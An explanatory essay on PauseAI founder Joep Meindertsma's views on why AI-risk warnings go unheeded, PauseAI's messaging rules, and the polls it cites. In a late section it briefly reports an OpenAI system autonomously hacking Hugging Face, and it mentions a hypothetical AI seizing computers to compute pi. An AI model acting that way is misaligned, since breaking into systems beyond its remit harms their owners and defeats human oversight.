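# Joep Meindertsma on how to talk to the public about AI risk

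## Who Meindertsma is and why he thinks warnings about AI go unheeded

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur and database engineer who founded PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Earlier he co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in political decisions, and became chief executive of the software firm Ontola. He put that job on hold to start PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, when he was 31. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a Politico article on the group's first protest, Volpicelli (2023) traced Meindertsma's worry about AI to a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Other accounts trace it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to an AI far more capable than people at practically everything.

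PauseAI's *About Us* now lists him as founder and chair of the global board. The chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer whose appointment the group announced in late 2025 in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Most of what Meindertsma has said about persuading people dates from 2023 and 2024, before that change.

PauseAI demands an international halt to building frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. Smaller models and those already in use would stay legal. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), an interview with the podcast's host Spencer Greenberg, Meindertsma admitted that he did not know exactly how to define "provably safe", or whether anyone could build such a system. He defended the vagueness by arguing that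 a pause is reversible, unlike the creation of superhuman intelligence.

### An argument accepted but not felt

Meindertsma bases his advice on how to warn people about AI on his view of why warnings fail. He thinks many people can follow, and even accept, the argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. They then carry on as before, he thinks, because they do not internalise the risk, by which he means feel it as real and personal. He explained this most fully soon after the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in a published conversation with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety.

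Meindertsma's first explanation is habit. People keep doing what they have been doing and expect next year to look like the last few. He thinks they do update, but slowly and only on what has already happened, so in late 2023 they were adjusting their careers and predictions to the previous year's AI and ignoring the systems about to arrive. Existential risk is harder to worry about because the systems that would cause it do not exist yet, so people have to extend a trend into the future and then picture what goes wrong. Ivanov compared this to his experience of living in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. In the last days beforehand he came to see that war was possible, but only intellectually, and he was shocked when it started.

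Meindertsma's next explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. He pictures the mind as a graph of connected thoughts, which a new idea can enter only if it fits the thoughts already there. People can accept that they will eat cornflakes tomorrow without changing any other belief, but they reject the claim that flying spirits will murder them in their sleep because accepting it would require changing so many. Resistance is especially strong when an idea obliges people to behave differently. The claim that AI may kill them does this because it implies that they ought to do something about it. Most listeners aren't lobbyists, politicians or safety researchers, and they can't see what to do. Meindertsma thinks the resulting sense of powerlessness is part of what drives them into denial.

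Meindertsma describes many forms of denial. He told Clearer Thinking that some people dismiss the risk as science fiction, some say they would rather not think about it, and some reply that it won't matter because everyone will be dead. Talking to Ivanov, he added people who believe that dangerous AI is far off, that it will behave well by default, or that nobody will build it unless it is safe. He also included those who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, a view he attributed to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. From Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, he borrowed the idea that a person has to work through layers of "cope", first believing that superintelligence will never come and then that it won't come soon.

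His most unusual claim is that AI safety selects for people who are good at compartmentalising, or keeping an idea apart from their feelings. To conclude that AI could end humanity, a person has to be comfortable reasoning at length about strange and frightening hypotheticals. He thinks the people who reach that conclusion are those who can do this without feeling bad, and that the same ability may keep them from ever responding emotionally to the risk they believe in. He counts himself among them. For seven years he found the risk interesting but saw it as somebody else's problem. Around the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, he began to imagine it happening in his own life, and he cried every few days for about two months, in what he later took to be grief.

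The evidence for this selection effect is a handful of conflicting anecdotes. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, describes a respected professional in the field who did not find the work motivating "at a gut level", as they did work on poverty or animal welfare. Greenberg similarly said that he thought about the worry fairly regularly, but that it stayed mostly abstract. Ivanov, however, had panic attacks when he first took AI seriously, and he reported that most of his clients from AI safety were anxious about existential risk. People who see a therapist are not a representative sample of a profession, but his own case suggests that fear brings some people into the field, though neither man had numbers on how many.

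### Four difficulties and a remedy

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an unsigned web page that seems from its references to date from 2023, covers much of the same material under four headings.

- **Difficult to bring up.** The first time someone raised existential risk from AI at the White House, the response was laughter, on camera. Others then fear the same ridicule.
- **Difficult to believe.** Many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong so far, so a new prediction sounds like one more doomsday cult.
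- **Difficult to understand.** People feel they could solve the problem themselves, say with a stop button or by raising the AI like a child, and they underestimate how hard it is to make an AI pursue what its makers intend.
- **Difficult to act on.** Humans instinctively fear heights and big animals with sharp teeth. A superintelligent AI sets off none of these instincts.

Little of this is new or specific to AI. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist (2019) summarised a similar diagnosis from the journalist Bryan Walsh, who applied it to asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war as well as AI.

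Meindertsma's remedy follows from his point about powerlessness. If people reject bad news partly because they can do nothing about it, campaigners should give them something to do along with the news. Greenberg contrasted this with shoppers who learn that a clothing shop exploits child labour. Some will deny it or explain it away, but some will buy their clothes elsewhere, because they can. Most people see no such option with AI. Meindertsma agreed, and said he was trying through PauseAI to give people "a source of hope", in the form of protests to attend and letters to send to their representatives. He said that if people hear dark news together with a way to prevent the outcome, "maybe they are more likely to actually believe" it.

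The claim should keep its "maybe", because Meindertsma offered it as a hunch and cited no experiment. An easy test would be to give two groups the same warning, give only one of them a letter to send, and ask both how likely they think the danger is. A campaign group also has its own reasons to like the theory that joining a campaign overcomes denial. And if taking action does help people accept a warning, it would work just as well for a false alarm, because it makes a belief easier to live with whether or not the belief is true.

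### Disagreement as coping

A bigger problem is that the diagnosis fits almost any response, so it is hard to name one that would count against it. On Meindertsma's account, people who say superintelligence is distant are coping, as are people who expect it to be safe, and those who accept the risk and stay calm are compartmentalising. He told Ivanov that even taking action is a way to cope, as are denying the problem and deciding to like the outcome, and added that the two of them were still coping too.

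His example of flying spirits shows where the graph goes wrong. A person who rejects that idea is thinking well, because rejecting claims that clash with most of what one knows keeps out nonsense. It is a fault only when the claim is true. So we can't use the graph to judge whether people who reject the AI warning are making a mistake. The same goes for two items on PauseAI's list of psychological obstacles, the unbroken failure of past doomsday predictions and the mostly good record of new technology. Both are evidence, though perhaps weak (nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction). A sceptic who cites them has given a reason, and the right response is to answer it.

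Meindertsma and Ivanov anticipated some of this. They warned at the start of their conversation that they were both "doomers" and would find it easier to spot wishful thinking in the other camp. They allowed that optimists may have strong and valid arguments, and that worried people have delusions and unhealthy coping mechanisms of their own. Ivanov said it flattered his ego to belong to a group of very smart people working on perhaps the most important problem in the world, and he suspected that depression and belief in doom feed each other. Meindertsma wondered whether he was motivated partly by the threat that AI posed to his software company. A hostile reader could use these remarks to explain PauseAI entirely in psychological terms, but that explanation would not show whether its members are right about AI.

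Meindertsma also argues on the merits, and he is more convincing when he does. When Greenberg suggested that dangerous AI might not be close, Meindertsma granted that one can pause too early, but said he already put the chance of the next training run producing a dangerous system above 1%, which was more than he would accept. He answered the objection that less scrupulous developers would carry on by saying that governments could monitor the very narrow supply chain for advanced chips. Neither answer depends on psychology. His talk of coping is most useful for explaining why someone let a bad argument pass, once there are independent grounds for calling it bad.

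The best support for the coping account is Yoshua Bengio's explanation, quoted by PauseAI, of why he took so long to worry. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, says it is very hard for one's ego to accept that the work of decades might be dangerous, and he thinks he did not want to think about it much. His testimony carries some weight because he is describing himself, although he is also explaining a view he has since dropped. PauseAI adds that it should surprise no one that some of the fiercest deniers are AI researchers. But some of the most prominent people giving the warning, including Bengio, are also AI researchers.

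### What the disaster research supports

For evidence about people in general, PauseAI relies on normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a threat and assume that life will go on as usual. It states that about 80% of people show symptoms of this bias in disasters. Its sources here are written for a general audience. It quotes Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, and its definition is word for word the one in The Decision Lab's online explainer *Why do we believe that nothing bad is going to happen?*

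The central example is the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, where survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving and some stopped to shut down their computers. The official report by the US standards agency NIST (2005) drew on more than 1,000 new interviews with survivors. In *How to Get Out Alive*, Ripley (2005) describes how Elia Zedeño heard the explosion from the 73rd floor, felt the tower lurch, and wanted someone to shout back that everything was O.K. PauseAI describes the same wish in people who keep asking for opinions until someone reassures them.

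The behaviour is real, but it differs greatly from the public's response to warnings about AI. Zedeño was reacting within seconds to a danger she could hear and feel, whereas people who hear about AI are weighing a forecast on which experts disagree, and it is sensible to ask around about a forecast. Most of the people below the impact zones got out alive, in good order, so their calm did not stop them from acting. Observers can apply the label "normalcy bias" only once they know the disaster was real, because people who rightly shrug off a false alarm behave in the same way. Calling the public's reaction to AI normalcy bias therefore assumes that the warning is correct.

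PauseAI's other case is the engineer Roger Boisjoly, who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. PauseAI says his managers did not want to believe him. Its quotation from Boisjoly shows that he reached the people who could stop the launch and that they overruled him, but not what they felt.

Effective Thesis' *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, a guide for students looking for research topics, notes that relatively little research directly addresses how people reason about existential risk, though there is plenty of related work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This ranking is consistent with people failing to internalise the risk,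 but also with their simply thinking it unlikely.

Individual cases are ambiguous in the same way. Ivanov remembered Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance of human extinction at around 15% while calling a pause too extreme. Ivanov found this bizarre and took it as a sign that even people who know the risk do not respond to it emotionally. In September 2026 Amodei publicly and urgently called for a pause, as NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic* reported. The danger may have come to feel real to him, or three years of more capable models may have changed his estimate of it or his view of whether his competitors would stop too. Meindertsma's own conversion can also be read either way, since GPT-4 both frightened him and gave him new evidence.

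## How he advises people to word the risk

PauseAI gives its volunteers six rules in its *Communication Strategy*: defer to experts, use simple language, show emotion, stress uncertainty, make individuals feel responsible and inspire hope. In October 2024, PauseAI's *Theory of Change* had only the first three, with a line or two on each. PauseAI added the other three and fuller reasons during 2025, and later moved all six to a separate page. That page is unsigned, so the wording may not be Meindertsma's. But he was leading the group in October 2024, and several of the rules match what he said in interviews in 2023 and 2024.

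### The rules and how he follows them

PauseAI tells volunteers to defer to experts because the scenario is so extreme that many people instinctively dismiss it as crazy talk. It advises them to show people surveys of AI researchers and mention that the three most cited AI scientists all warn about existential risk. This makes sense for campaigners without technical credentials, but the deference is selective, since Meindertsma counts Richard Sutton, also an eminent AI scientist, among the people who are coping. Surveys are less prone to this problem than a list of worried scientists.

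Simple language helps because jargon loses people, many of whom are not native English speakers. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives similar advice and suggests saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk". PauseAI doesn't fully follow this advice itself, since its rule about experts contains the word "x-risk".

Meindertsma speaks most plainly when he uses analogies. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from July 2025, he borrowed one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. People who build a road don't plan to kill ants, but if there is an anthill underneath, the ants die. The analogy shows in nontechnical terms why an AI could wipe people out without hating them. His other example was an AI that takes over the world's computers to calculate pi as effectively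 as possible. Both examples assume an AI that people could not stop, an assumption many sceptics doubt.

He compared AI chips to uranium enrichment equipment to explain how governments could enforce a pause. Countries can get that equipment only if they accept monitoring and safety checks, and he wants the same terms for anyone who buys advanced chips. He also said that superintelligence is probably harder to build than a nuclear bomb, and that "we can prevent countries from making nuclear bombs". But nine countries have nuclear bombs, and he thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, so the comparison is a better argument for monitoring chips than for expecting the monitoring to succeed.

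He is less clear about what would end a pause, because he couldn't define his standard, "provably safe". Talking to Greenberg, he came closest when he described it as a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. Greenberg pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, because you can hit someone over the head with it. Meindertsma also called current systems "provably not safe", because users have got round the restrictions on virtually all of them. That shows that the restrictions fail, but not how much harm follows. PauseAI makes the same demand more simply, asking for a halt until "we know how to do it safely", which doesn't promise a proof that may be impossible.

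In the same interview he said that people argue too much about what superintelligence is and should talk far more about which capabilities are dangerous. His example was software flaws that the makers haven't discovered yet. In 2024 he put the price of one at about $100,000. If AI cut that to a few cents, attackers could find many of them and use them during the weeks that defenders need to patch their systems. Listeners can follow this argument without imagining a superintelligence.

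He worded the risk differently in July 2023, when he published *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction* in TIME with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate. They warned of a "godlike AI" that would outsmart people as people outsmart insects, and they asked readers to understand recursive self-improvement, inner misalignment and the aggregation of human preferences.

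### Fear and uncertainty

PauseAI wants volunteers to show their worry and anger because seeing emotion gives other people permission to feel it. It also says people will only take in the message if the speaker's manner fits it. But when PauseAI broke with PauseAI US, a separately run organisation, over tone in 2026, it said that it does not attack people's character and that the problem is their actions. Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* objected that people need to judge one another's character to know whom to trust.

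The next rule is to stress uncertainty. Volunteers shouldn't say that AI will take over, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which Meindertsma describes as AI that can do all of humanity's intellectual work) will arrive in a specific number of years. PauseAI argues that nobody can predict the future, and that a significant chance of disaster soon is enough reason to act.

A speaker can admit uncertainty and still show fear. Someone waiting for a biopsy result is frightened because they don't know what it will be. But doing both in front of an audience is hard, because listeners probably judge how sure a speaker is partly by how upset he seems.

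Meindertsma's own feelings don't fit the rule well. Greenberg said that he himself felt anxious about AI rather than sad, since people feel sad about what they have lost and anxious about what they might lose. Meindertsma replied that he felt mostly sad and didn't think he felt anxious. By Greenberg's distinction, someone who feels this way already expects the worst, but Meindertsma's case for a pause needs only a small chance of disaster.

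He has also sounded surer than the rule allows. In the TIME article, which came before the rule, Barten and Meindertsma compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Nobody can predict his moves, they wrote, but "we can predict the outcome: we lose". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the cleverer side doesn't always win. The reader said he could beat a top chess program if it started without its queen, and that an angry bear would beat him in a cage despite his PhD. He added that we know Carlsen would win from the many games he has played, but we have no such record for a war between humans and AI. Another reader replied that an AI would also have far more knowledge and speed. That may be right, but the chess analogy leaves out any advantages the AI would start with.

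In July 2025 Corporate Crime Reporter asked Meindertsma about the journalist Karen Hao's view that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. He called the argument naive and possibly a form of coping, then defended the claim that machines will outsmart people at some point, although Hao's point was about timing. PauseAI's own rule offers a better answer, that nobody knows when AGI will arrive and a significant chance that it will come soon is reason enough to be careful.

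### Responsibility, hope and the things to avoid

PauseAI wants individuals to feel responsible. It says people deeply want to believe that someone is in charge and protecting them, but "there are no adults in the room right now". This could backfire, because by Meindertsma's own account of why warnings fail, people resist an idea more when it obliges them to act. Feeling responsible is also hard on the campaigner. Meindertsma told Ivanov that when he thought he might have botched an email to a politician, he felt he was putting lives at risk, and that he sometimes had to hide from the truth to function.

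Hope is supposed to make the responsibility bearable. PauseAI argues that dread stops people from acting and that fatalism is comfortable because it lets them do nothing. It therefore advises volunteers to say that AGI is not inevitable, that the public supports a pause, and that countries have banned technologies before, such as blinding laser weapons and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. These bans show that treaties are possible, though neither required governments to give up anything they valued as much as they now value AI.

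Volunteers may use AI for research and ideas, but they mustn't publish AI-generated images or videos, because opponents could call them hypocrites. They also mustn't take sides in party politics or spread rumours, because the group would lose its credibility. Finally, they mustn't practise tactical self-censorship, which means saying less than they believe, or asking for less than they think necessary, to stay credible.

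The strategy also recommends talking to the general public, existing supporters, students, journalists, politicians and trade unions, whose members' jobs are at risk. It advises against spending much time on "AI geeks", who probably know the arguments already, or on effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. This saves volunteers effort, but it also means they seldom hear from the people best placed to spot their mistakes.

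### Self-censorship and politicians

Meindertsma argued against self-censorship to Ivanov in 2023, though he granted that it is often reasonable for an individual. People who say everything they fear can look crazy, he said, and then nobody takes the message seriously. He said that since he had started campaigning, more people than ever thought he was a lunatic. Ivanov felt the same pressure. He thought superhuman AI might be two years away but was tempted to tell people it was ten.

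A lobbyist who tones down the message may well do better in a particular meeting. But if all lobbyists do it, politicians never learn how worried the experts are or what they think is necessary. Meindertsma said this was already happening, with large AI governance organisations asking for less than they should while he heard much harsher demands in private. He didn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't check his claim.

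The argument is good, but it shows only that somebody has to be frank. A movement with some blunt campaigners and some cautious lobbyists would be enough. PauseAI's current leaders describe a similar division of labour. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI leaves most policy briefing to other organisations and works on building public pressure.

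Da Rui and Fournes also doubt that politicians mainly lack information. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, more or less believes it, and does nothing because no voter has ever raised the subject. They report that the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. PauseAI's website still attributes the core problem in politics to a lack of information and of "emotional internalization". If da Rui and Fournes are right, being frank with voters matters more than being frank with politicians.

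PauseAI now has a tool that lets people send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute. The theory is that politicians care more about how many people write, and how committed they are, than about the wording. A volunteer in Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, recalled spending about six hours on a first email. At the volunteer's first meeting, a politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The Australian group now shares sample emails and tells people that getting in touch at all matters most.

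### Extinction first or jobs first

In a 2026 playbook, PauseAI advises spokespeople to begin with what people already see, such as AI writing emails, generating images and replacing customer service staff, rather than with science fiction. They should then say that far more powerful systems are on the way, that there may be less than a decade left, and that nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Meindertsma had conceded to Corporate Crime Reporter that his own examples "sound pretty science fiction".

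The playbook recommends that spokespeople cite the AI companies' own forecasts as evidence on timing. These are easy to quote, but the companies have a commercial interest in making them. One sample line is that if the companies are "even half right, we need to act now", which conveys urgency without committing the speaker to a date.

The best evidence for starting with everyday harms comes from people who share PauseAI's worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential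 risk came last.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether a warning about extinction moves nobody or only fewer people than a warning about jobs. It also records what people say would move them, not what they do. One bad sentence can lower a theme's ranking, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. According to the abstract, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

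Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result much as Meindertsma would. They think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Like him, they suspect that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to think about extinction and keep working. But they conclude that campaigners should talk about a different subject, while Meindertsma would pair the bad news with something people can do. Their study ranked six subjects, so it didn't test his approach. They also acknowledge that the 1983 film *The Day After* shifted opinion on nuclear weapons by showing mass death, which is awkward for their argument. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, the trouble with extinction may be that people can't picture it, and a concrete account of an AI-run cyberattack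 might work better than either a godlike AI or a lecture on job losses.

One PauseAI Global staff member tried recruiting people through any complaint they had about AI, expecting them to become concerned about extinction later, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year, the staff member decided that this was wrong. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The staff member thought that even success would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction, and that extinction should be central to everything, including protests about current events. This is one person's account of a few failures, and copyright worries fewer people than jobs or children do.

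PauseAI has since tried again to reach people through worry about jobs. da Rui and Fournes describe a 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses that worry to start conversations about extinction. In France it brought in six partner organisations and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. Those figures don't show how many people went from worrying about jobs to worrying about extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated in reply that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The Australian group tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

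Speakers can start with jobs, but stopping there would break the rule against self-censorship. Someone who attended a London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned existential risk. PauseAI had organised the march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, focuses on AI's existing harms. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, which every national chapter must adopt, calls dealing only with today's harms "a fundamental error" because AI keeps getting more powerful.

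Critics outside the movement object on moral grounds to putting extinction first. In Bits of Freedom's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), Nadia Benaissa, a policy adviser at the Dutch digital rights group, argues that when AI bosses warn that AI will kill us all, they seem to care mostly about the word "all". She writes that AI already kills people, citing Israeli weapons in Gaza and American bombing in Iran. She also points to the water and energy that data centres use, and to an EU law on AI that will not apply in full until August 2028. She criticises company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and doesn't mention PauseAI.

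Walraven (2026), in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, similarly argues that a focus on hypothetical risks hides actual harm. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets too much attention. That may be true among politicians and journalists, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly any members of the public search online for "AI extinction".

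PauseAI does talk about deepfakes, surveillance and job losses, but mainly to argue that they will get worse. The pause it proposes wouldn't help the people Benaissa has in mind, because armies could go on using the systems they already have. She would therefore still disagree with PauseAI even if it changed its wording.

The two sides have come closer on one point, though. Benaissa mentions, as an example of AI getting out of control, that an OpenAI system acting entirely on its own hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. This is close to the danger Meindertsma described to Greenberg in 2024, and spokespeople who want to begin with something that has already happened can now use this example.

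## PauseAI's collection of opinion polls and how he uses it

Volunteers who follow PauseAI's rule about deferring to experts need surveys to cite. The group lists them in *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, an unsigned page on its website. In January 2026 the page had 17 entries, each giving the people surveyed, the pollster and a result in a line or two. Surveys of AI researchers come first, then polls on how much the public worries about catastrophe, then polls on what people want governments to do. Few entries have a date and none has a sample size.

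Meindertsma uses surveys of researchers to show newcomers that worrying about extinction is respectable, and polls of the public to show politicians that voters would back drastic measures. He told Greenberg in 2024 that the public was more concerned than he had expected, and he thought it a shame that politicians weren't taking such measures seriously. He quoted three results from memory: three-to-one support for an international treaty banning superintelligence, about 70% for slowing down, and about 60% for banning superintelligence. The last two match entries on PauseAI's list. The entry closest to the first shows 49% for a treaty and 20% against, or about five to two. He also used the polls to give listeners hope, telling them that "many people support a pause; we can actually do this".

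### The test flight

In his 2025 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, Meindertsma asked whether you would board a test flight of a new plane if the engineers thought there was a 14% chance that it would crash. The same question appears in PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. The number comes from one of the expert surveys, run in 2022 by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers about the future of their field. It is the respondents' average estimate of the chance of "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)".

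That average is a mean, and a few high answers can pull a mean far above what most people said. The median was 5%, so at least half the researchers answered 5% or less. If ten researchers answered 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50%, the mean would be 14% and the median 5%, and the two highest answers would make up nearly two-thirds of the total. PauseAI's list of polls gives both figures, but the test-flight question uses only the mean.

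The mean can be defended, since passengers who can't tell which engineer to trust, and who treat each one as equally likely to be right, should put their own risk at 14%. But "engineers think there's a 14% chance" sounds like the view of a typical engineer, and the typical answer was 5%. Meindertsma could use 5% without weakening his argument, because nobody would board a plane with that risk either. It is 1.5 million times the risk of death on a commercial flight, which the University of Queensland (2026) puts at one in 30 million.

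A more serious problem is that aircraft engineers have test data and records of earlier crashes, while AI researchers have nothing comparable for superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The researchers' average in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 14% to 19.4% depending on the question's phrasing. In another survey on PauseAI's list, AI safety researchers gave answers from about 1% to about 99%. Even so, most passengers would stay on the ground if the engineers disagreed that much.

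The analogy also leaves out what people might gain. A passenger can skip a test flight and take another plane, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases thinks people will die if it is delayed. For that person, a risky operation is a better comparison, and patients accept a 5% chance of dying when the illness is bad enough. Meindertsma could reply that a surgeon asks the patient first. He complained to Greenberg that a small group was deciding the fate of humanity without giving anyone else a say.

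The public seems to like the aviation standard. In a survey of 933 Australians, the University of Queensland found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. But people who expect that level of safety may not be willing to give up a useful product to get it.

### What the public polls asked

The most striking result in PauseAI's collection is that 72% of Americans want AI to slow down and 8% want it to speed up. PauseAI credits the polling firm YouGov, which questioned 1,001 US voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, commissioned the poll and announced the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

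The two numbers probably come from different questions. In AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until January 2024, 82% chose to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose to "speed up development". On a separate question, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to speed them up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* reported the 82% and 8% figures at the time, and the AI Policy Institute now uses them on its home page. The apparent mix-up changes little, because slowing down leads by at least 60 points on either question.

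Only 49% of the same voters supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", with 25% against. PauseAI doesn't list this result, although such a pause is much closer to its demand than a general wish to go slower. It lists 83% for the share who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but the AI Policy Institute gave both 83% and 86% in one press release. The breakdown recorded by AI Impacts adds up to 86%, including 33% who thought a catastrophe only "somewhat likely".

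PauseAI cites two other American results from the AI Policy Institute. People supported "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" by 70 to 14, and "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence" by 49 to 20. Many people seem to like the treaty and ban in the second question less than the goal in the first. TIME reported in 2024 that earlier polling by the institute had found 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans in favour of the goal.

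British polls show similar results. According to PauseAI, YouGov found that 74% of people in the UK wanted the government to prevent superhuman AI from being created quickly, and over 60% supported a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. In another YouGov poll, which PauseAI added to its list after October 2024, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% backed outlawing "smarter-than-human" models.

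The poll result that best supports PauseAI's demand comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it reported that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The full analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. A clear majority therefore supported a policy very similar to PauseAI's, although the institute, which commissioned the poll, wanted that result.

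### How wording changes the answer

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested how much a question's wording affects support for a pause. YouGov had recently tried three versions and found 58 to 61% in favour and 19 to 23% against. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. From the answers of 2,444 US adults, it estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

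Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. Hearing an opposing argument can't fully explain the difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short one and still found 60% support. The two organisations also recruited people from different online panels. Even in the less favourable poll, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

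Other American polls from 2023, as AI Impacts recorded them, cover a wider range. Public First is another polling firm.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April | Six-month pause on some AI, after a message in favour | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, mid-April | Six-month pause on some AI | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause on some AI research, after arguments from both sides | 51% | 25% |
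| AI Policy Institute, July | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Public First, March | Ban on new AI research | 24% | 48% |

The questions differ in what they propose as well as in their wording, and a ban on all new AI research goes further than PauseAI's proposal. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support NYT's Lawsuit vs. OpenAI* allows a cleaner comparison, because the same 1,264 voters answered two questions about the pace of AI in January 2024. 77% preferred going slowly and deliberately, while 8% preferred speeding up. But only 56% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 27% disagreed.

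Poll results also depend on whether people can choose to leave things as they are. Public First offered that option, and 39% wanted AI to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, found that 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which describes the institute's polling that year, reports that only about half thought AI was developing too fast, so some people apparently support slowing AI down even though they don't think it is moving too fast.

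The share of people who want AI to go faster varies little between polls. It was 8 to 12% in the polls that asked directly, and just 2.5% told the Sentience Institute that development was too slow. A campaigner can safely say that few people want AI companies to speed up, but the claim that "most people want a pause" needs to include the question the poll asked.

### Two versions of the list

PauseAI has changed its own wording too. In October 2024, it wrote that "only 18%" of AI researchers in the 2022 survey thought the control problem, or how to keep AI under human control, was not important. By January 2026, it was saying that 82% thought the problem was important. The new version is easier to read, but it is equivalent only if all the other respondents called the problem important.

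The October 2024 list also included Rethink Priorities' pause result, rounded to 50% for and 25% against. The January 2026 list left out that result and a survey in which over 60% of AI engineers and startup founders put the chance of doom above 25%. The survey would have helped PauseAI's case, so the omissions don't all favour one side. PauseAI gave no reason for them.

Meanwhile, PauseAI had added a poll from Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, in which American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%. Volunteers who rely on the newer list will therefore think that about two-thirds of Americans want a pause, and they may first hear of the 51% figure from an opponent.

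### Whether voters care

Politicians who believe these polls may still do nothing if the issue has low salience, meaning that it is rarely on people's minds and has little effect on their votes. Greenberg suggested to Meindertsma that people may favour a slowdown when a pollster asks, but from day to day they think about health care, their children's education, or the issues that make them hate the other side. "I think you're probably right," Meindertsma answered. He agreed that people didn't talk much about AI, especially the risks that PauseAI cares about most.

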